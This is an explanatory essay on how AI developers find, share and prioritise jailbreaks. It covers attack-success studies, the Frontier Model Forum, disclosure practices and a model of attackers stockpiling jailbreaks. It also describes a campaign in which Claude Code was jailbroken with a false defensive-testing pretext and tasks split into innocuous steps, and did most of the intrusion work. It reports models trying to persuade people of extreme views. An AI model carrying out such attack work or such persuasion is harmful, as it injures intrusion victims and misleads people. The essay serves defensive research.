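Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the technology company Cisco ran nearly 7,000 attacks, each lasting several messages, on 15 closed models. Success ranged from about 8% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% on Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Switching reasoning on cut Grok's figure roughly in half. Within each of the main families of attack, such as role-play or gradual escalation, the gap between the most and least exposed models was often nearly as large as the overall gap. A family's success on one model is therefore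 a poor guide to its success on another. Cisco sells security products for AI, which gives it a reason to stress such weaknesses, but the differences between models are too large to dismiss.

### Replaying old attacks on four generations of Gemma

Transfer also matters within one company, because a developer wants to know whether old attacks still work on its next model. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) tested this on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, without a separate classifier in front of them.

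Mitra used an automated search to evolve attacks against each of four model generations. The search sorted the attacks by strategy, encoding and subject into a grid of 288 cells and kept the most successful attack in each cell. It then changed and recombined the attacks over 200 rounds. Mitra ran the search three times for each model and replayed each resulting collection of attacks on the other three generations. The same small language model judged all the answers.

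| Model | Success of attacks evolved against it | Success of attacks evolved against other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59.4% | about 49–52% |
| Gemma 2 | 45.5% | Not stated |
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 14–18% |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2, so developers can't assume that a newer model has kept its predecessor's protections. Mitra suspects that adding the ability to read images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but he can't rule out other changes in how Google trained it.

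Mitra takes the low transfer to Gemma 4 as a sign that its improvements go beyond the attacks used against earlier generations. That is plausible, but the figures are less informative about jailbreaks than they seem, because most of the difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 probably comes from how readily each answers harmful requests in general. Mitra also sent each model 400 plain harmful requests, and the evolved attacks succeeded only 7 to 14 percentage points more often. Plain requests therefore succeeded roughly 55% to 62% of the time on Gemma 3 and 20% to 27% on Gemma 4, more often than the replayed attacks did. The mix of subjects differed somewhat between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

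The overlap between collections supports this reading. Mitra compared which cells of the grid succeeded on Gemma 3 when the attacks came from different generations. Of the cells that worked for at least one collection, 66% to 75% worked for both, so mostly the same subjects and disguises succeeded regardless of which model the attacks had evolved against.

The judge is another weakness, because a larger model agreed with it only slightly more often than chance about which of 52 sampled answers were harmful. Attacks succeeded less often overall on Gemma 4 than on Gemma 3, but the results varied widely by subject. Gemma 4 gave no harmful answers on chemical and biological topics, while attacks seeking misinformation still succeeded 77% of the time.

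### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most formal channel between rival developers is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. The Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

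The voluntary agreement lets members share information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn to improve their safeguards, test their own models and generate synthetic training data to close known gaps, which seems to allow proliferation.

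A company can therefore put a shared jailbreak through the same process as one it captured itself. The main benefit is that the company can start before anyone has used the jailbreak against its customers. The RapidResponseBench results showed that even one example is useful.

Frontier Model Forum members have shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared or their success rates before and after the improvements. Outsiders can't find these figures themselves because the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

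FAR.AI's results suggest that joining the agreement isn't enough to produce strong safeguards. Google had been a member for well over a year when FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The techniques and defences were mostly public, so a lack of information can't have been the main problem. Sharing should help more with unpublished attacks, such as those from private bounties, but the Forum's reports don't show how often members share these.

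### Warnings from outside researchers

Researchers who find a weakness in several models can warn all the affected developers before publishing. FAR.AI did this with its leaderboard, giving the companies an unredacted report so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, developers and established security researchers can also ask for the unredacted report.

An earlier FAR.AI project offers some evidence of how developers respond to such a warning. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of extreme views when asked, without any jailbreak. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that later versions from all three companies made such attempts much less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI can't show that its warning caused the change, because the companies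 might have made it anyway.

The improvement didn't last in every model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT and Claude almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, but Gemini had got worse, even though Google had received the same warning as the other developers.

Independent testers also sometimes carry knowledge between companies. Davies describes how his team at the AI Security Institute found, reported and helped fix attacks on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. Testers who have learned what defeats one company's classifiers have a better idea of where to start on another's, even if confidentiality prevents them from passing on details.

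Someone working alone has a harder time sharing a jailbreak with several developers. In software security, coordinated disclosure means that the finder tells every affected company about a flaw, gives them time to fix it, and only then publishes. This approach would suit a jailbreak that works on several models, but companies' rules and responses make it difficult. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, Anthropic's bounty forbids participants from publishing findings without permission, and xAI answered one report of a universal jailbreak with an automated email.

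A neutral organisation could test a single reported jailbreak on all the major models and pass it to each affected developer with a common deadline. It would have to decide what to do when one company repairs the flaw in three days and another ignores it. Publishing the jailbreak would put pressure on the slow company but would also give attackers a working technique to use against its model. The organisation could compromise by publishing the general type of attack and the names of the companies that had not fixed it, while keeping the prompt private.

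### Sharing with the government

When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently, and it will send officials its threat reports before publishing them. It will also take part in a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that a June 2026 executive order created.

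The promise to share new safeguards is more useful than the notifications alone, because a government tester can then check whether a fix stops attacks beyond the one reported. But Anthropic didn't define "significant", and the promise doesn't require officials to pass a jailbreak on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

The events of June also show that sharing can go badly. By Anthropic's account, officials at first gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak in Amazon's report. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so a confidential channel for such reports already existed, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention that channel.

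### Why companies hold back

Companies may be willing to share an attack but not how they caught it, because anyone who learns which feature of a prompt a classifier reacts to can try to avoid that feature. Yet FAR.AI's results suggest that weaker developers mainly need help with defences. Developers can also disclose part of a defence. Anthropic, for example, published the general design of its Constitutional Classifiers, but its bounty rules forbid participants to describe the classifiers they attack.

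Competition law also limits what rival developers may tell one another, and a jailbreak report can reveal commercial information, such as what an unreleased model can do. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, and it allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security. This narrow scope probably makes legal compliance easier, but it may exclude a jailbreak that mainly helps people commit ordinary fraud.

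Companies also worry about what regulators will do with the information, and the Forum warns that members will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in keeping sharing voluntary, but the concern is reasonable after the Fable 5 case. Governments could reduce this worry by keeping confidential exchanges separate from mandatory reports of serious incidents.

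Every additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak. If each company that held a collection of jailbreaks had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% with six companies and 33% with twenty. A leak would do the most damage to companies that had not yet repaired their models. A company could limit the damage by sending a new jailbreak first to the developers whose models it works on, and to everyone else after those developers had fixed their models.

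The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. xAI and the Chinese companies that release strong open-weight models would be obvious candidates. In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on F5's measure of capability but scored only 46.58 for security. Sharing can help such a company train its next model, but it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

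## What visible jailbreaks leave out

Forums, bounties, account monitoring and exchanges between companies all supply jailbreaks that somebody has posted, reported or been caught using. A developer that learns only from these may suffer from streetlight bias, the error of searching where attacks are easy to see instead of where they matter most. (The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.)

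The charge that developers put their effort in the wrong place depends on four claims: they see some attacks much more easily than others, the attacks they see differ from the most dangerous ones, they set their priorities by what they see, and work on visible attacks does little to stop hidden ones. If the last claim is false, the charge fails even if the others are true.

### What each channel can see

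Each source of observed jailbreaks shows only some of them. Public communities show only what people choose to share, and a bounty shows only what its participants find on the questions the developer sets. Account monitoring can catch jailbreaks that people don't share, but it is limited to one company's service and relies on recognising suspicious accounts.

Stolen credentials make such accounts harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several attackers stole customers' API keys, which let programs use Claude, so their requests seemed to come from the keys' owners. One French-speaking hacktivist, who attacked European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign by switching between stolen keys to blend in with the owners' traffic. The report covers only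 attackers Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many others the company missed.

Investigators also choose which cases to study. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify the owner's techniques, which probably excluded many people who revealed little. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers became more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

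### Common techniques and dangerous ones

The same 832 accounts are some evidence that a technique's frequency is a poor guide to its danger. The team matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. These accounts averaged 56.4 on the risk score, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique predicted high risk as well. A developer that ranked techniques by how often it saw them would put lateral movement near the bottom. However, part of the link comes from the scoring, because Anthropic designed the score and gives such hands-on activity a high weight.

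Anthropic detected a more concrete case, an espionage campaign, in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using stolen passwords.

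The jailbreak itself was simple. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on its own. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. By Guru's count, the group used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Its software set it apart by letting Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

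Anthropic found the campaign through account activity, not public posts. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A developer watching forums might have known the pretext, since public tutorials often use false claims about who is asking, but would not have learned that anyone was using it to break into government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and improved its cybersecurity classifiers.

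Monitoring caught the group because it was so active, and only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. A slower group using several stolen keys might have gone undetected for much longer. The case therefore supports a particular form of the second step of the charge, because the danger came from how the attackers connected ordinary requests, which a collection of jailbreak prompts doesn't record.

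### The view that most misuse is cheap and familiar

GTG-1002 also fits the opposing view, that attackers mostly use simple methods because these work. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations on several measures of complexity, including vocabulary variety and how far the text can be compressed. The jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex, even in specialised jailbreaking communities. Their complexity stayed stable over time, while the models' answers became less toxic. The researchers conclude that human ingenuity limits jailbreaks and question the idea of an escalating arms race.

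If that is right, visible jailbreaks are a fairly good sample of all jailbreaks, and a developer that repairs them well will stop most misuse. Anthropic's 2026 cases also support this. Individuals working alone now use methods that resemble those of GTG-1002, partly because anyone can download software that automates the steps of an attack. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and novel, so ordinary misuse is probably simpler still.

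But the study covers only conversations the researchers could see, so it can't show whether better attackers are going undetected. Its measures also apply only to the text of conversations. GTG-1002's requests were designed to look like routine technical work and might well have scored as ordinary on every measure. Even if nearly all misuse relies on known methods, a few unusual attacks could still cause most of the harm.

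### Why a capable group might wait

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a Substack post, gives a reason to expect hidden attacks. A jailbreak is more valuable on a more capable model, and using it now makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. A group that expects its jailbreak to keep working may therefore save it for a later model. Other skilled groups may not have tried to jailbreak models yet, because today's models are too weak for their purposes.

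The post models this with a formula. The jailbreak's chance of still working halves every *h* months. A working jailbreak is worth 1 unit today and gains another unit each time the AI model's capability doubles, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting *Δ* months is then 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ). This is highest when the attacker waits *h*/ln 2 − *τ* months, or about 1.44*h* − *τ*. If that number is negative, using the jailbreak immediately is best.

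The post sets *τ* to 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The formulas then give these results.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to use it | Chance that it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Now | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | After 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
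| 12 months | After 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | After 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

The result depends mostly on the half-life, which nobody outside these groups knows. The post compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws unknown to the vendor, and cites an estimate that zero-days typically survive for about five years. Jailbreaks probably last much less time, because developers replace their models and classifiers several times a year and a saved jailbreak has to work on every replacement. An unused jailbreak's half-life could still be much longer than the few days in which Anthropic hopes to repair a known one.

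The model also leaves out some reasons not to wait. It assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak all at once, but a careful attacker could use it a little now and more later. It also treats money next year as equal to money today, which is unrealistic for many criminals. For an attacker who values a gain a year away at half of one today, a 12-month half-life would be equivalent to a 6-month one, and the best wait would fall from 13 months to 4.4 months. According to the post, the value of misuse might also grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

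The post says it is reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. It concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards, since they see only the attacks people are willing to reveal. This follows if such groups exist, which the argument makes plausible for governments, since they can wait, but less so for criminals who need income.

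### What could show that attackers are holding back

A stockpiled jailbreak should leave traces, because its owner has to check occasionally that it still works. When a new technique appears in a serious attack, a developer could search its older logs for small trials of it. Few developers may have logs that go back far enough. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Fable 5, which is too short to find a trial from six months earlier. Another sign of stockpiling would be an attack that succeeds within days of a major release, from an account with no history of failed attempts. Prices on criminal markets could also be evidence, if buyers pay more for an exclusive jailbreak than they could earn from it on current models.

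The evidence so far is thin. Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, and only one case of other misuse, in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. This could mean that attackers were holding back, that the safeguards stopped them, or that monitoring missed them. There was also little time to observe misuse, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only three days in June and then again from July.

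Some groups plan ahead. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, but it kept attacking other targets with the access it had rather than waiting for future models. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find flaws in network equipment and kept the working exploits in a private collection. This is direct evidence that the group stockpiled software exploits, but not that it stockpiled jailbreaks.

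GTG-1002 did not wait for a better model either. But a group loses little by revealing a jailbreak that relies on a false job description, and GTG-1002 could have kept a better one in reserve.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Biologists face a similar problem when they can't catch every animal they want to count. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second group and check how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers also use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version with two inspectors, which needs the number of defects each found alone and the number both found.

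A developer could estimate how many jailbreak techniques it has missed by comparing what its bounty programme and its monitoring find. In a hypothetical year, the bounty programme finds 40 techniques and monitoring finds 50, with 10 found by both. Monitoring therefore found a quarter of the bounty programme's techniques. If it also found a quarter of all techniques, its 50 are a quarter of 200. The two channels together found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 techniques, so an estimated 120 remain unseen.

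The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have made the overlap 7 or 13 techniques, which would give a total of about 286 or 154. It also assumes that every technique is equally likely to turn up and that the channels work independently. If some techniques are easier to find than others, both channels will tend to catch those, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

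There might, for instance, be 100 easy techniques and 200 hard ones. Each channel might have a 30% chance of finding any given easy technique, while the bounty has a 5% chance of finding any given hard one and monitoring has a 10% chance. On average, the numbers of finds would be the same as in the example.

| | Total | Found by bounty | Found by monitoring | Found by both | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
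| Easy techniques | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 49 |
| Hard techniques | 200 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 171 |
| All techniques | 300 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 220 |

The true total would be 300 instead of 200, and more than three quarters of the unseen techniques would be hard ones. A jailbreak that its owner never uses or reports cannot appear in either channel, so the calculation leaves it out.

The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic's standing bounty covers only biological threats, while much of what the company finds through monitoring concerns hacking. Two channels that cover different areas will overlap little, even if each has caught nearly everything in its own area. A developer should compare channels within one domain. It also has to count rewordings of the same trick as one technique, or it will miss overlaps and inflate the total.

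### How far visibility sets priorities

OpenAI starts from the harms it wants to prevent, rather than simply repairing whatever it sees most often. For GPT-5.6, its cybersecurity planning centred on an attack on industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It also wrote test examples for dangerous behaviour it had not observed in its own traffic. For biology, it designed six test tasks around novel threats it is still preparing for, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from red teamers who attempted the tasks.

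Visible jailbreaks still attract resources. Anthropic considered the jailbreak in Amazon's report minor, but trained a classifier specifically for it because the government's order had made it urgent.

The draft severity scales could build in some of this bias, because they give a jailbreak more points if attackers can easily discover it. Suppose a public jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 3 for ease of discovery on the Frontier Model Forum's scale, while a hidden one that restores nearly all of the model's dangerous ability scores 3, 3, 1 and 0. Adding the scores ranks the public jailbreak higher, 9 to 7, although the framework's limits on the other scores might reverse that.

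Giving a public jailbreak extra points makes sense when a developer is deciding what to fix now, because anyone can use it. It makes much less sense when the developer is deciding where to search next, because most of the search would then go to attacks it can already find. A low score for ease of discovery can also be wrong. If skilled testers took two months to find a jailbreak, a government with a larger team may have already found it and kept it secret.

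Safeguards don't seem to improve without effort from developers. Davies said that the improvements he had seen came mainly from effort and investment, although some researchers had once expected smarter models to recognise harmful requests without much extra work. A developer therefore can't assume that the areas it neglects will become safer too.

### A test that found nothing and testers who did

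Public techniques can miss jailbreaks that experts find. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's mostly public techniques produced no universal jailbreak, while the AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round. The same happened with GPT-5.5.

The two tests measured different things. Timm and colleagues sent each attack as a single message, with at most a scripted follow-up, and gave the model no tools, while the institute's testers could adapt their attacks and try long hacking tasks. Timing may also explain part of the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, after OpenAI had worked to repair the jailbreaks the institute reported, although the institute expected more testing to find others.

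A pass on FAR.AI's test therefore means only that the developer has dealt with the lit area fairly well.

The leaderboard also produced evidence against the charge. On Grok and Gemini, the red teamer's guided attacks succeeded in much the same domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means an identical order). If experts generally attack this way, a developer that repairs the visible weak points also repairs the hidden ones. However, the red teamer had to choose from the same list of techniques as the random search, and both models had weak safeguards. The institute's results suggest that on stronger models, experts succeed by using techniques outside the list.

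### Searching beyond the known attacks

One remedy is open-ended red teaming, in which testers get credit for finding new kinds of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure this. The paper treats fixed tests as useful for comparing models, but its system also writes new attacks during each run, with a limited number of queries. It scores the novelty of each finding by how far it is from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known attack families. It also checks whether each finding can be reproduced and how severe it is, and counts how many of six threat categories the findings cover. These other measures are needed because a very unusual attack can do no harm.

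*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that automated testing searches a stated threat model efficiently but never finds harms that the threat model omits. Developers therefore also need people who can choose their own goals, which a bounty with eight fixed questions doesn't allow. These should include people who know languages, professions or criminal methods that the developer's staff don't.

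Developers can also divide testing time by possible harm instead of the number of reports. Suppose one kind of attack produces 900 reports a year and does 1 unit of harm each time, while another produces 3 reports and does 1,000 units each time. The rare attack would get 0.3% of testing time if developers divided it by reports, but 77% if they divided it by total harm. Estimates of harm are much less certain than counts of reports, and an unseen attack has no count, so a developer should also reserve some time for serious harms that nobody has attempted. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. After studying the 832 accounts, it expanded its classifiers and probes to cover techniques associated with high risk scores, and began developing ways to detect long autonomous attacks that don't fit the standard catalogue.

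Held-out attacks can show whether repairs work on attacks the developer hasn't seen, especially if the developer holds out every attack from one channel. It could train a filter on jailbreaks from its bounty and test it on those that monitoring caught. If the filter blocks 95% of new bounty attacks but only 60% of those from monitoring, the bounty is a poor sample of real misuse. To avoid leaving customers exposed, the developer can train a separate test copy without the held-out attacks and train the deployed filter on everything.
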